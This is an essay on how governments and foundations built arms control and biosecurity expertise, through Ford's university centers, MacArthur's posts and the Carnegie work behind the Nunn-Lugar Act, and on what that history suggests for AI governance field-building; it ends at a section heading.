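# How arms control and biosecurity expertise was built, and what it offers AI governance

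## What arms control and biosecurity experts do, and why AI governance looks to them

Arms control and biosecurity are small professions dealing with weapons and diseases that could kill very large numbers of people. Arms control sets agreed limits on weapons and their use to make war less likely or less destructive. Biosecurity policy aims to prevent and prepare for deliberate, accidental or natural outbreaks of dangerous disease. From the late 1950s on, governments and a few foundations built up both professions by funding university posts, seminars, fellowships, laboratories and meetings with scientists from rival countries. AI governance covers the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer the development and use of AI, and the study of them. People who work on it now look back at the spending on arms control and biosecurity because they are trying to build their own body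 of experts.

### Who the experts are and what they produce

Arms control experts work in foreign and defence ministries, weapons laboratories, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, and many work in several of these over a career. They mostly produce documents, such as estimates of what a rival's missiles can do, draft treaty articles, testimony to legislators and books, though some build instruments. Much of their work is on verification, which means checking by technical means or inspection that a party keeps an agreement.

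The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a fair example of what arms control experts do. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their missile defences very small but could go on testing the parts, so each needed a way to tell a missile-defence radar from an ordinary one. According to Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the negotiators wrote technical definitions into the agreement, covering the power and antenna size of search radars and how either side could test its anti-aircraft missiles. Few diplomats could draft such a clause without help from a radar engineer.

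Arms control is often confused with disarmament and nonproliferation. Disarmament means abolishing weapons, whereas arms controllers generally accept that both sides will keep some. Nonproliferation means preventing more states or groups from getting nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. One person may well work on all three, but in the 1950s and 1960s people took sides between arms control and disarmament.

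Biosecurity experts are more scattered, working in health and agriculture ministries, defence departments, high-containment laboratories, schools of public health and think tanks. They write rules for handling dangerous pathogens, run exercises in which officials act out an epidemic, plan vaccine stockpiles and disease surveillance, and advise governments on the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons. The outbreaks they worry about may start in nature or by accident as well as from an attack, and the equipment that makes a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. They therefore spend more time with hospitals and laboratories than arms controllers do, and less time negotiating.

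### The first generation

The first arms control experts came out of the Second World War. American physicists who had worked on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), or on the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project, kept their contacts in Washington, and the armed services repeatedly asked them to study particular military problems. For one study, Project Charles, twenty or more MIT physicists worked on the air defence of North America and advised the government to start building it promptly. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), the best-known account of this community, notes that time in a wartime laboratory or a military summer study was still a useful qualification for advising the government decades later.

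A second source of arms control expertise was the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. Its economists and mathematicians had little experience of war and strongly favoured calculation. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician there, studied how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers, and later missiles, before they left the ground. This vulnerability became RAND's main concern and led to the central idea of arms control. If a country's nuclear forces cannot survive a first strike, its leaders have a reason to fire early in a crisis, which makes both sides less safe. Thomas Schelling, an economist who moved between RAND and Harvard, concluded that each side benefits when the other's retaliatory weapons can survive an attack.

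Many officers found this odd because it seemed to imply that the United States should not target Soviet missiles, and perhaps should not defend its own cities even if that became possible.

Physicists then gained a way into arms control policy by advising the president. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, President Eisenhower set up the eighteen-member President's Science Advisory Committee. One member, Jerome Wiesner, was an MIT engineer who had just directed the staff of the Gaither Committee, a government study of how to defend the country in a nuclear war. Wiesner later wrote that the study convinced him that no defence effort could spare the population enormous losses, and that his work on disarmament began on the advisory committee. In August 1958 the president's science adviser joined the Committee of Principals, which coordinated arms control policy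 among the heads of the State Department, the Defense Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Central Intelligence Agency. The government created a permanent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961.

Meanwhile the theory took shape in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT people met in joint seminars, an arrangement the Ford Foundation later paid to make permanent. In the fall of 1960 the journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control. Demand was so strong that the publisher rushed out an enlarged edition early in 1961, sold all 20,000 copies and printed more, which was unheard of for such a specialised book. The same year, Schelling and Morton Halperin published a short book that gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to make it less destructive if it came, and to cut the cost of preparing for it.

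The group's favourite word was stability, but its members meant different things by it. According to *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, a summary of a talk by the historian Benjamin Wilson published by CISAC, a Stanford security studies center, strategic analysts meant a fixed balance in which neither side dared to strike. Wiesner, a control engineer by training, meant something closer to a thermostat, a comprehensive system of controls that would keep correcting the arms race through feedback.

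### The agreements

Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, treats the agreements of 1963, 1968 and 1972 as the foundation of the arms control regime. The main ones, with two later treaties, are these:

- 1963: Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They could still test underground.
- 1968: Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force from March 1970. Most of the world's states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons; India, Pakistan and Israel were among those that refused to sign.
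- 1972: ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement, together called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Each side could have two missile-defence sites, later one. For five years the two sides also froze their launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, at 1,056 American and 1,618 Soviet. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.
- 1987: Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States withdrew in 2019.
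- 2010: New START. The United States and Russia each accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The treaty expired in February 2026.

### How experts might change what governments want

The usual way to argue that experts influenced these agreements comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts whom decision-makers consult, and who share basic values, beliefs about causes and tests for deciding whether a claim is true. Members must also work on a common policy project, but they need not be natural scientists or come from one discipline.

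A leader who does not understand how a technical problem works cannot easily tell what is in the country's interest, so the leader asks specialists. Haas stressed that the specialists supply an interpretation of how the process works and what will probably follow from each choice, rather than raw data or guesses about a rival's intentions. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can outlast the leader who first asked for it.

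Adler's article, in the same issue, applied this to nuclear weapons. He argued that an American epistemic community created the shared understanding and practice of arms control. He described this as a kind of evolution, in which ideas appear, governments select some, and those spread.

Most of the innovation took place between 1958 and 1960, when Schelling and the others worked out the theory of stable deterrence. Adler described them as several factions that found common ground against rivals, including strategists who hoped to fight and win a nuclear war and peace groups that wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

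The American government chose among competing ideas, and for a while in the 1960s it was not clear which would win. The test came over missile defence. Arms controllers argued that a shield over American cities would threaten the Soviet ability to retaliate, and that the Soviets would answer by building more missiles. Scientists made this argument in congressional hearings and the press. Herman Kahn, a strategist who favoured missile defence, complained that about ninety percent of the scientists who normally spoke in public on defence questions opposed it. In August 1969 the Senate approved money for President Nixon's Safeguard system only after the vice-president broke a tie.

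The American theory then spread to the Soviet Union. RAND analysts reported in the early 1960s that Soviet military planners had no interest in it, and in November 1964 Moscow paraded what looked like a missile-defence system of its own. But by 1972 the Soviet Union had signed a treaty built on the idea that both sides should stay vulnerable. Adler traced this change of mind partly to track-two dialogue (unofficial talks between rival states' experts, the results of which may reach their governments). The best known of these talks were the Pugwash conferences of scientists.

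The selection was not permanent, because a later government can drop an idea that an earlier one adopted. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) contrasts the logic of the 1960s Cambridge community with the different logic that the Reagan administration and its successors used, and with current views that value freedom of action over predictability.

### The objection from interests

Historians have since studied the records of the leaders who signed the agreements, and many think Adler gave the experts too much credit. Cameron argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their dominance. The 1963 test ban helped to keep West Germany from building a bomb, after years of crisis over Berlin. The nonproliferation treaty was a response to a fear in both Washington and Moscow that nuclear weapons would make smaller states harder to manage. By late 1970 Nixon was stuck in Vietnam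 and needed a success somewhere, so the White House sped up the SALT talks. He used the arms controllers' language only afterwards, to sell the result to Congress, though he privately doubted the deal. Kuklick (2007) concludes in *Blind Oracles*, a history of American strategic thinkers, that many brilliant ones at best supplied a rationale for policies that politicians had adopted for political reasons.

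Maurer adds evidence from inside the Pentagon that officials who rejected Schelling's theory supported a treaty that seems to embody it. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy David Packard did not believe in mutual vulnerability. They thought American engineers could build far better missile defences than the Soviets could, and they wanted all twelve Safeguard sites. When they saw in 1969 that Congress would not pay for these, they backed strict limits on both sides so that the Soviets could not get ahead. Once funding seemed possible again, they asked for four American sites to every Soviet one.

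This argument weakens the case for the experts' influence, but leaves them with more than Kuklick allows. It explains well why the two governments wanted a treaty, but less well why they chose missile defence as the weapon to limit strictly. The scientists' earlier work helps explain that choice. Laird and Packard changed course because of Congress, where opponents had drawn on the scientists' testimony. It is hard to say how much the opposition owed to that testimony and how much to anger over Vietnam; Cameron attributes it mostly to Vietnam. There is even less evidence of the experts' influence on the Soviet side. Adler himself listed other reasons for Moscow to sign, including the American lead in technology, the wish to lock in parity and the hope of saving money. Haas also granted that the distribution of power limits what any network of experts can do.

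Benjamin Wilson, now at Harvard, has a different complaint. Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), an article on his book *Strange Stability*, reports his view that the early arms controllers ended up protecting existing arrangements and closing off more radical change. One reason he gives is money. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, the scientists who advised the government and warned the public also developed weapons for companies and federal projects.

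### Why people in AI governance read this history

AI puts governments in much the position that Haas described. Officials must decide on a technology they do not fully understand, rival states are developing it too, and any agreement between them would need someone able to check it. Adler's article is encouraging for people who would like to supply the missing expertise. *The emergence of cooperation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends it to effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and compares Adler's scientists and strategists to their movement. One commenter had already drawn on Adler for lessons about military AI. Others take a warning from the same period. In *Strange Stability*, Matias (2026) compares scientists' 1968 warnings of nuclear catastrophe with this year's warnings about AI, and draws on Wilson's book to point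 out that such experts also gained money and power. Both readings are relevant to field-building, which means deliberately paying for the people, jobs, institutions and networks that a young field needs.

### Four questions to ask of a program

The dispute over Adler shows how hard it is to tell whether spending on expertise achieved anything. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on such communities had been limited to single cases and to groups of scientists. This makes it easy to find a group near a decision but hard to show that the group influenced it. Four questions help, and they apply to a university center as well as to a biosecurity fellowship.

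The number of people a program trained or employed is the easiest thing to find, but you can learn little from it alone. Eisenhower's committee, for example, had eighteen members.

Wiesner took part in the Gaither study in 1957 and co-edited a book against missile defence in 1969. An expert needs to stay in the field for roughly that long to be there when a decision comes up, and whether they can depends heavily on how their work is funded. An endowment is capital that a donor gives to an institution, which spends only the yearly return, so a post funded this way can continue after the donor loses interest. Core support is a grant that an organisation may spend on its general running and not only on a named project. With project money alone, a centre may lose its people when the project ends.

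The strongest evidence that an expert influenced policy is a draft, a piece of testimony or a measuring method that appears in the final agreement. Having known the right officials is much weaker evidence.

The last question is what would have happened without the grant or program. Dates can help, since officials can't have got an idea from experts if they held it before the experts arrived. But dates seldom settle the question. Specialists still disagree on whether Soviet military doctrine began to shift in 1964 or at the end of 1966, and American scientists were far from the only influence on Moscow in those years. A fellowship can also have impressive alumni and still have changed very little, if it picked people who were going to enter the field anyway.

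## The Ford Foundation's university centers for arms control

By the early 1970s the people who had made arms control a profession were growing old, and hardly anyone was training their replacements. The physicists of the Manhattan Project and the strategists of RAND had learned the subject by building weapons, studying them or advising presidents. A student who wanted to make a career of it had few places to go. William Kaufmann had taught security topics at MIT since the 1960s, and three Stanford professors had started an arms control class in 1970, so *Our History*, the account Harvard's Belfer Center gives of its own origins, goes too far in saying that universities at the time offered no courses on arms control and international security.

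Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, saw this as a danger to arms control. He had gone to the first Pugwash conference in 1957 and had advised Eisenhower on disarmament. He shared the worry with McGeorge Bundy, a former Harvard dean and national security adviser to President Kennedy, who had run the Ford Foundation since 1966. Steven Miller, who later directed the Harvard center's security program, used documents and colleagues' memories to reconstruct how the plan began. By his account, the two men asked who would succeed the wartime experts, and how arms control could make progress without a community of people working on it. According to a local legend that Miller says only might be true, they sketched the answer on a napkin over a pitcher of martinis at a summer meeting in Aspen, Colorado.

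Ford had paid for arms control research since the early 1960s, mostly through grants to individual scholars such as Henry Kissinger and through the joint Harvard and MIT study group. In October 1972 its staff wrote a paper asking whether the field needed university centers. Bundy also convened a panel of consultants, including the economist Carl Kaysen and the physicist Richard Garwin. In March 1973 Ford's board appropriated $4.5 million, roughly $30 million in today's money, for research and teaching on international security and arms control. According to the foundation's annual report, the money was meant to train scholars and scientists who could give expert guidance and to renew the field's stock of ideas.

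### Which universities got the money

Accounts differ on who received the first grants. Kaysen, in an obituary of Bundy written 25 years later, recalled that Harvard received the first and largest grant, and that Stanford, Cornell and MIT used similar grants from about the same time to create new centers. Ford's annual report for 1973 lists the first recipients as Harvard, Cornell, MIT and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva, but not Stanford. According to a history by CISAC, the Stanford center, Ford gave Stanford money in 1973 only to develop a course and a textbook, and a five-year grant for training, research and outreach followed a year later. This probably explains the difference.

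Kaysen was also wrong if by "similar" he meant the size of the grants. Cornell got $400,000 over five years, while Miller puts Harvard's share at $3 million, two-thirds of the whole appropriation. *A $4 Million Vote of Confidence*, a 1977 article in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, instead describes Ford's support up to then as smaller annual grants. Both accounts can be right if Ford paid the $3 million in annual installments.

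Some of the universities built on earlier work. The chemist Franklin Long, who had been an assistant director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the early 1960s, founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970. MIT's program opened in 1976 under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The MIT Security Studies Program's *History* lists three origins, one of them Bundy's decision to endow a series of centers. A brochure from the program lists only two, Kaufmann's teaching and a set of seminars that Ruina and a colleague ran in the mid-1970s, and does not credit Ford. Sources also disagree on when Harvard's center was founded. Harvard Gazette's *Paul Doty, 91, founder of Belfer Center* (2011) gives 1974 as the year Doty founded it, while the center itself gives 1973.

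At Cornell and Stanford, and probably at MIT, Ford's money enlarged work that professors had already begun and would have continued on some scale. At Harvard, Ford offered a large sum on its own initiative, and a center of that size seems unlikely to have opened without it.

### How a center worked

Harvard's center, called the Program for Science and International Affairs until 1978, supported eleven graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in its first academic year. By the next year it had four directors and 21 research fellows. A fellow typically stayed a year or two, had an office among others working on the same problems, and wrote a dissertation, a book or some articles. The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1979-1980* shows Barry Posen and Stephen Van Evera finishing dissertations there, Posen's on how armies arrive at their doctrines and Van Evera's on how military policy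 can cause wars. Posen became director of MIT's program in 2006.

The directors had the fellows work together. According to the Belfer Center's *Overview* of the same year, the center ran three working groups, on defense and development, energy and security, and nuclear forces and doctrine, and expected each to produce a book or a set of journal articles. Fellows presented their research at one seminar series and heard visitors speak at another. They also taught sections of a course called "Technology, War, and Peace", which had 62 students that year. The center edited *International Security*, a quarterly journal it had started in 1976. According to The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift*, the head of the MacArthur Foundation's security program called the journal "the most important in the field" when the foundation later gave it a grant.

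The centers' other main feature was their mix of natural and social scientists. A physicist can work out whether a satellite would spot a new missile silo, but a political scientist can better judge whether the Senate would accept the answer. Doty kept half his time for his biochemistry laboratory, while two of his deputies taught public policy. Stanford gave its center two directors, the China scholar John Lewis and the physicist Sidney Drell, and has kept one scientist and one social scientist in charge for much of the time since. Even before Ford's grant, physicists and political scientists at Cornell had worked together on a study of American bombing in Indochina, based on open sources and published in 1972. The study counted long-term environmental damage as well as civilian casualties, which was unusual then, and American military academies kept it on their reading lists into this century.

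Stanford contributed mainly through teaching. Lewis met the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and the law professor John Barton during the campus protests against the Vietnam War, when the three found that students knew little about war or how governments make security policy. In 1970 they began teaching a course together called "Arms Control and Disarmament." With the 1973 Ford grant, Stanford produced *International Arms Control: Issues and Agreements*, which became the standard textbook, so students at universities without Ford grants could learn the subject too. Stanford faculty still teach a later version of the course, and thousands of undergraduates have taken it.

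The centers also worked directly with officials. In 1977-78 the Harvard center held a conference with the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on the economic consequences of arms agreements and another with the State Department on arms sales. According to the Belfer Center report for that year, Robert Metzger, a young researcher, advised two congressional committees and helped organise papers on the issues likely to come up when the Senate debated SALT II, the 1979 treaty meant to follow the 1972 agreements.

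### Who came out of the centers

The Harvard center had more than 400 research fellows in its first 25 years. By 2023 it counted over 1,400 alumni, including faculty, students and staff as well as fellows. MIT's program has awarded about 82 master's degrees and 128 doctorates.

The Belfer Center's *BCSIA Annual Report, 1977-1978* lists 41 former members of the research staff with their current employers. Seven worked for the United States government or army, and about half were at universities, including two at Stanford and one at the Graduate Institute in Geneva. Others were at research organisations such as Brookings and RAND. Antony Blinken, the future secretary of state, gave a higher figure for government in *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School*, an article he wrote as a Harvard student, which put the share of the center's fellows who ended up in Washington at about 35 percent.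 The gap is smaller than it looks, because the list shows only where people were in 1978, while Blinken's figure includes later moves. Still, the center at first sent more people to universities than to government.

Some of the center's people did reach high office quickly. When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor associated with the center, went to the State Department and chaired the government's committee on nuclear nonproliferation. The administration also quickly adopted the conclusions of a study of nuclear power that Nye had co-written. Albert Carnesale, Doty's deputy, became a State Department consultant and led the American delegation to the technical committee of an international review of nuclear fuel. But Carnesale had helped to negotiate SALT I before the center existed, and Nye was an established professor, so it is hard to credit the center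 with launching either man's career.

The same caution applies to the best-known alumni, two secretaries of defense. William Perry left Stanford in 1993 to serve as deputy secretary and became secretary a year later, but he had already run the Pentagon's weapons research in the late 1970s. Stanford gave him a base between government jobs. Ashton Carter, a physicist whom President Obama appointed in 2015, is a stronger case, since he spent most of his career outside government at the Harvard center. He also took part in the Harvard work that preceded the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991, which paid to secure Soviet weapons.

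Stephen Flanagan's move from the Harvard center to the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence shows how hard it is to connect a person's career to a policy decision. In 1979 the committee concluded that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance with SALT II well enough. If Flanagan had any influence there, it may not have been in the direction an arms control center would be expected to want. Blinken found that Doty and Michael Nacht, by then the center's associate director, readily admitted that links between research centers and particular policies are difficult to identify. Nacht still thought the work was worthwhile because it raised the general level of awareness.

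The movement of people to Washington also depended on who was president. Doty told Blinken that it slowed under Ronald Reagan because little had been happening on arms control until shortly before then. Yearly grants are poorly suited to keeping people through such periods.

### From yearly grants to endowment

In 1977 Ford gave Harvard $4 million to turn its program into a permanent center, which opened at the Kennedy School of Government in July 1978. The Harvard Crimson quoted an associate dean, Ira Jackson, calling the gift one of the largest in Harvard's history. He said that with an endowment, the staff would not have to do "job shop" contract studies for the government or depend on "soft" money that might not be renewed the next year.

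The center continued to take government money. In 1979-80 the Department of Energy paid for its study of energy and security and for research on radioactive waste, and an army missile-defense office co-sponsored one of its conferences. Ford also kept contributing. The center still depended on outside funders, but the endowment meant it would survive if any one of them left. It came through the first years after the Cold War, when most of the large foundations lost interest in security and funding for the whole field fell. In 1997 the Belfer family gave the center new capital, and the center took the family's name.

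Stanford's endowment took longer because the university had to match the money. Ford awarded it in 1978, along with endowments for three other centers, and Stanford finished matching it in 1983. Cornell's endowment is the most instructive because its terms were very carefully written and the university did not keep them.

Ford's first grant to Cornell provided $80,000 a year. As it ran out in 1978, Ford offered $500,000 to support the Peace Studies Program for ten more years and then endow it permanently. Cornell had to add $250,000, bringing the fund to $750,000. At a 5 percent annual payout, a common rate for endowments, the fund would provide $37,500 a year, less than half of what the program had been receiving. Apparently to narrow this gap, Ford also required the university to pay the program $30,000 in the first year of full operation and to raise that sum for inflation in line with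 the university's operating budget. Together, the two payments would have given the program about $67,500, not far short of the original grant.

Cornell never paid the $30,000 a year. It gave the program some office space and administrative help, both of which shrank over time. Its president, Frank Rhodes, had also written to Bundy that the university would seek more endowment so that the income kept up with inflation, but it did not. Judith Reppy, a member of the program, found the commitment in the files, and in 1983 a Cornell vice president drafted a memo conceding that the university might be "delinquent". Later attempts to get administrators to acknowledge the debt failed. Inflation alone would have raised the $30,000 to nearly $150,000 a year by 2025, and university budgets grew faster than inflation. Even without any increase, payments from 1988 to 2025 would have totaled more than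 $1.1 million, well above the endowment.

Nobody at Ford enforced the agreement. Bundy left in 1979, the foundation's interests moved elsewhere, and its later staff had no reason to remember a letter from 1978. The $750,000 in the bank was the only part of the agreement that lasted, and the program has survived and is now named after Reppy. A donor who wants a university to keep paying would do better to put the money into the fund at the start, or to make each instalment depend on the university having paid its share.

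### MacArthur's posts for scientists

Thirty years after Doty and Bundy, the MacArthur Foundation in Chicago repeated their argument. Its July 2002 announcement of a Science, Technology and Security Initiative quoted the foundation's president, Jonathan Fanton: "We need a successor generation". The scientists whom the Manhattan Project and the Cold War had drawn into public policy were retiring, and so were their students.

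Ford's centers could give a physicist a fellowship, but only a university department could give tenure, and physics departments did not regard the analysis of nuclear weapons policy as physics. Biology departments took the same view of biological weapons policy. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, made this point in Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003) and added that he knew of no new American faculty appointment in the area since the end of the Cold War. Reppy said that Cornell had no doctoral students working on nuclear weapons.

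MacArthur responded by funding permanent faculty posts for their first three years, on condition that the universities funded them afterward. Nine American universities received grants in the first round, mostly of $1 million to $2 million. In *MacArthur Launches $50 Million Science, Technology and Security Initiative* (2003), the foundation promised more than $50 million over six years, ten new tenured posts and 100 shorter positions for postdoctoral and mid-career researchers.

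The ten posts are hard to find. Physics Today counted five, at Georgia Tech, Cornell, Princeton, Illinois and Carnegie Mellon. MacArthur's description of the nine grants mentions only four new faculty posts, one each at Cornell and Georgia Tech and two at Princeton. Harvard used its $946,000 to continue six fellowships it already had. Many of the universities spent the money on existing positions, which probably helped those programs but did little to enlarge the profession. This is a common problem with grants for a named purpose, because a university that would have paid a salary anyway can use the grant for that salary and spend its own money on something else.

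The universities that did create posts filled them with new people. Princeton hired Christopher Chyba, who became co-director of its program on science and global security in July 2005; The Daily Princetonian (2006) credits the grant with making the appointment possible. Cornell, which had not kept its promise to Ford, kept this one with its provost's support. It created a professorship shared between the Peace Studies Program and the department of science and technology studies, and The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grant for Peace Studies Renewed* (2006) reports that Kathleen Vogel, a specialist in biological weapons, held it. The program also used MacArthur money to employ George Lewis, an expert on missile defense. Visibility may explain the contrast with 1978. A university can skip a yearly payment without outsiders noticing, but it cannot easily stop paying for a professorship it has advertised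 and filled.

### A small circle

Critics of the Ford program can point to how few people ran it. Bundy had been a dean at Harvard, and Harvard got most of the money. Doty did not have to spend much time on proposals. Ford had already been paying since 1963 for a committee he chaired, which met Soviet scientists to discuss disarmament, according to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the committee's papers. Garwin sat on the panel that advised Ford on the program and was a fellow at the Harvard center in 1974-75. Enid Schoettle, a fellow in the same year, moved to the Ford Foundation and later wrote the trustees' paper on its security and arms control program. Doty's two deputies worked as consultants to Ford while it was funding their center. The Belfer Center's advisory committee in 1977-78 included Garwin, Thomas Schelling, the founders of the Cornell and MIT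 programs, and three people on leave in the Carter administration.

The case for this approach is that it was fast and the field was tiny. Bundy made the program a personal priority and went around Ford's usual procedures, and the first fellows were in residence within months of the board's vote. An open competition in 1973 would have had much the same people applying and judging. Long at Cornell and Lewis at Stanford had also shown by 1970 that they meant to do the work with or without Ford.

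That defense is fair for the first grants but weaker for the evaluations that followed, since people who move between a foundation and the centers it funds are unlikely to report that the centers are failing. It also doesn't address the universities that never got to apply. When the MacArthur Foundation entered the field in 1984, it spread its money much more widely, giving $133 million to 655 recipients in seven years, some of them in anthropology, sociology and literature.

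The circle affected which opinions counted as expert. Martin Sherwin, a historian of the arms race, complained to Blinken that centers of this kind have "intensely personal characters", so nobody can tell in advance how they will develop. He thought a center should above all be a serious critic of government, with no obligation to share officials' assumptions. But the Harvard center did let in people who disagreed with its directors, at least as fellows. Its researchers in 1977-78 included Randall Forsberg, who was lecturing to peace groups on disarmament and soon afterwards launched the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, and Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance. An army officer had been a fellow the year before.

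### Attacks from left and right

Critics on the left charged that arms control had made the arms race orderly without stopping it. Alva Myrdal, a former disarmament negotiator for Sweden, argued along these lines in 1976. The 1972 agreements limited launchers but left both superpowers free to put more warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads while the talks went on. On this view, centers that trained people to negotiate such agreements made the build-up look respectable and drew money and talent away from disarmament.

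Some of Ford's grantees partly agreed. In the introduction to Stanford University's *Third Interim Report to the Ford Foundation*, the biologist Joshua Lederberg wrote that SALT's limits had at best led to faster advances in weapons technology, and at worst had set a minimum as well as a maximum size for the two arsenals. He also took up the political theorist Hedley Bull's argument, published in the Harvard center's journal, that bargains between superpowers protect the existing distribution of power, partly at the expense of smaller states.

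He argued in defense that the talks had value in themselves. Over years of negotiation, each side could learn what the other needed for its security, and politicians at home had to think about offers they would otherwise have ignored. He made this argument with some reserve, presenting these benefits as secondary ones that people look for when the main results disappoint. The argument is reasonable but hard to test, and it is convenient for people whose profession consists of talks. The better reply to Myrdal is that the ABM Treaty stopped both sides from building the large missile defenses they had been planning, and that no government in the 1970s was offering disarmament as the alternative.

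Conservatives who thought the United States could win an arms race had the opposite complaint, that the centers were a lobby for agreements with Moscow. Doty gave them some support when he told Blinken that his center "definitely has an arms control bias" and was "a bit more to the left of things". Physicists gave them more in the 1980s, when missile-defense experts from Cornell and colleagues at Illinois organised a national boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in the top twenty American departments had pledged not to work on it. The experts had technical reasons to think the shield would fail, but an official who favoured it could hardly treat their advice as neutral.

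Nacht answered that hawks thought the center dovish and doves thought it hawkish, and that this gave it credibility. Its journal did make an effort to print articles on all sides, but a center can publish its opponents without hiring many of them. Conservatives had institutions of their own. One was the Center for Strategic and International Studies at Georgetown, which liberals in turn accused of promoting hard-line strategies. Another was a program at the University of Southern California, which Keith Payne (2025), a former Pentagon official and one of the program's later heads, recalls in *Defense and Strategic Studies*. Foundations on the right, such as Smith Richardson and Olin, also paid for security studies. An incoming administration could therefore choose its experts from institutions that already agreed with it, as Carter's had from Harvard.

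## Carnegie, MacArthur and the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991

Paul Doty and Michael Nacht had conceded that they could seldom connect the Harvard center to a particular policy, but in November 1991 the connection was unusually easy to see. The Soviet Union was falling apart with about 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, and opposition in Congress had just forced the sponsors of a Soviet aid plan to abandon it. A physicist from the Harvard center then explained to senators how those weapons might fall into the wrong hands. Twelve days after the first plan was abandoned, the Senate voted 86 to 8 for a similar one, which let the Pentagon spend defense money on guarding and destroying Soviet weapons.

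The law was named for its sponsors, Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. Ford's endowment helped keep the Harvard center open, but the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation paid for much of the research and many of the meetings that preceded the law. In *Nunn-Lugar Report*, the historian Benjamin Soskis (2013) collected what the participants and the foundations later wrote about the law. Nearly all of them had some reason to think well of the result, so the Senate debate record is a useful check on their accounts.

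### Two foundations enter the field

Carnegie had long funded work on education and peace, but nuclear policy became one of its main concerns only under David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who became president in 1982. The next year he started a program called Avoiding Nuclear War. It funded research on arms control and Soviet-American relations, supported the American institutions that did it, and helped them work with Soviet scholars.

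Hamburg also set out to bring the researchers together with politicians. Carnegie and a smaller funder, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, paid for dinners in Washington where their grantees discussed long-term security with members of Congress and officials. Carnegie and MacArthur both supported seminars that former senator Dick Clark ran at the Aspen Institute, where legislators and scholars spent a week on a single subject, such as relations with Moscow.

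MacArthur's program was much broader. Ruth Adams, a former editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, ran it for its first seven years, when the foundation's many recipients received an average of about $200,000 each. But between 1984 and 1989 MacArthur also made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The last, worth $5 million over five years, paid for much of the work Brookings then did with Harvard and Stanford.

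That work was called cooperative security. John Steinbruner, who directed foreign policy studies at Brookings, developed the idea with Ashton Carter, the physicist who directed the Harvard center, and William Perry at Stanford. Steinbruner and his colleagues wanted to go beyond limits on weapons and have rival militaries work together so that no country could prepare a large attack. Amir Pasic's *Foundations In Security* compares this to preventive medicine, and the older idea of collective security, in which allies stand ready to defeat an aggressor, to acute care. Applied to nuclear weapons, cooperative security meant that Americans had a direct interest in the safety of Soviet warheads and might reasonably help pay for it.

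Carnegie renamed its program after the idea of cooperative security and funded a consortium that joined the three institutions with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (a separate organisation) and Moscow's Institute for the Study of the USA and Canada. It also funded, through Brookings, a task force on preventing proliferation. Hamburg later recalled that he, Perry, Steinbruner, Nunn and Lugar made up the task force's steering committee. Carter and Perry also remembered meeting both senators often at Carnegie's meetings. The three researchers published their general statement of cooperative security only in 1992, after the law had passed, so senators are more likely to have learned the idea in these meetings than from a book.

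### The proposal that failed

In August 1991 Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev and held him captive for three days. Shortly afterwards, Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was at an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest when another participant invited him to Moscow. There he repeatedly asked Gorbachev who had controlled the nuclear weapons during the coup. In a 1995 speech at a White House forum, Nunn recalled that Gorbachev's answers were glib and that he was plainly uncomfortable with the subject.

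Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House, wanted to send the Soviet Union $1 billion in humanitarian aid. The House and Senate had already passed their defense bills for the coming year, and Nunn and Aspin inserted a joint proposal while members were reconciling the two versions. It covered humanitarian aid, the conversion of arms factories, environmental cleanup, housing and training for discharged missile officers, and help with transporting, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons.

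Members objected that neither chamber had debated any of the proposal, which Nunn later admitted was a fair complaint. Many also regarded it as foreign aid, which was unpopular with voters, and the White House gave little support. The two chairmen withdrew it on 13 November. In some accounts, including Soskis's summary, senators voted against the proposal and then changed their votes, but according to Nunn it never came to a vote. The senators who changed their minds that month were reversing their stated positions, so no roll call shows how many there were.

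### Twelve days in November

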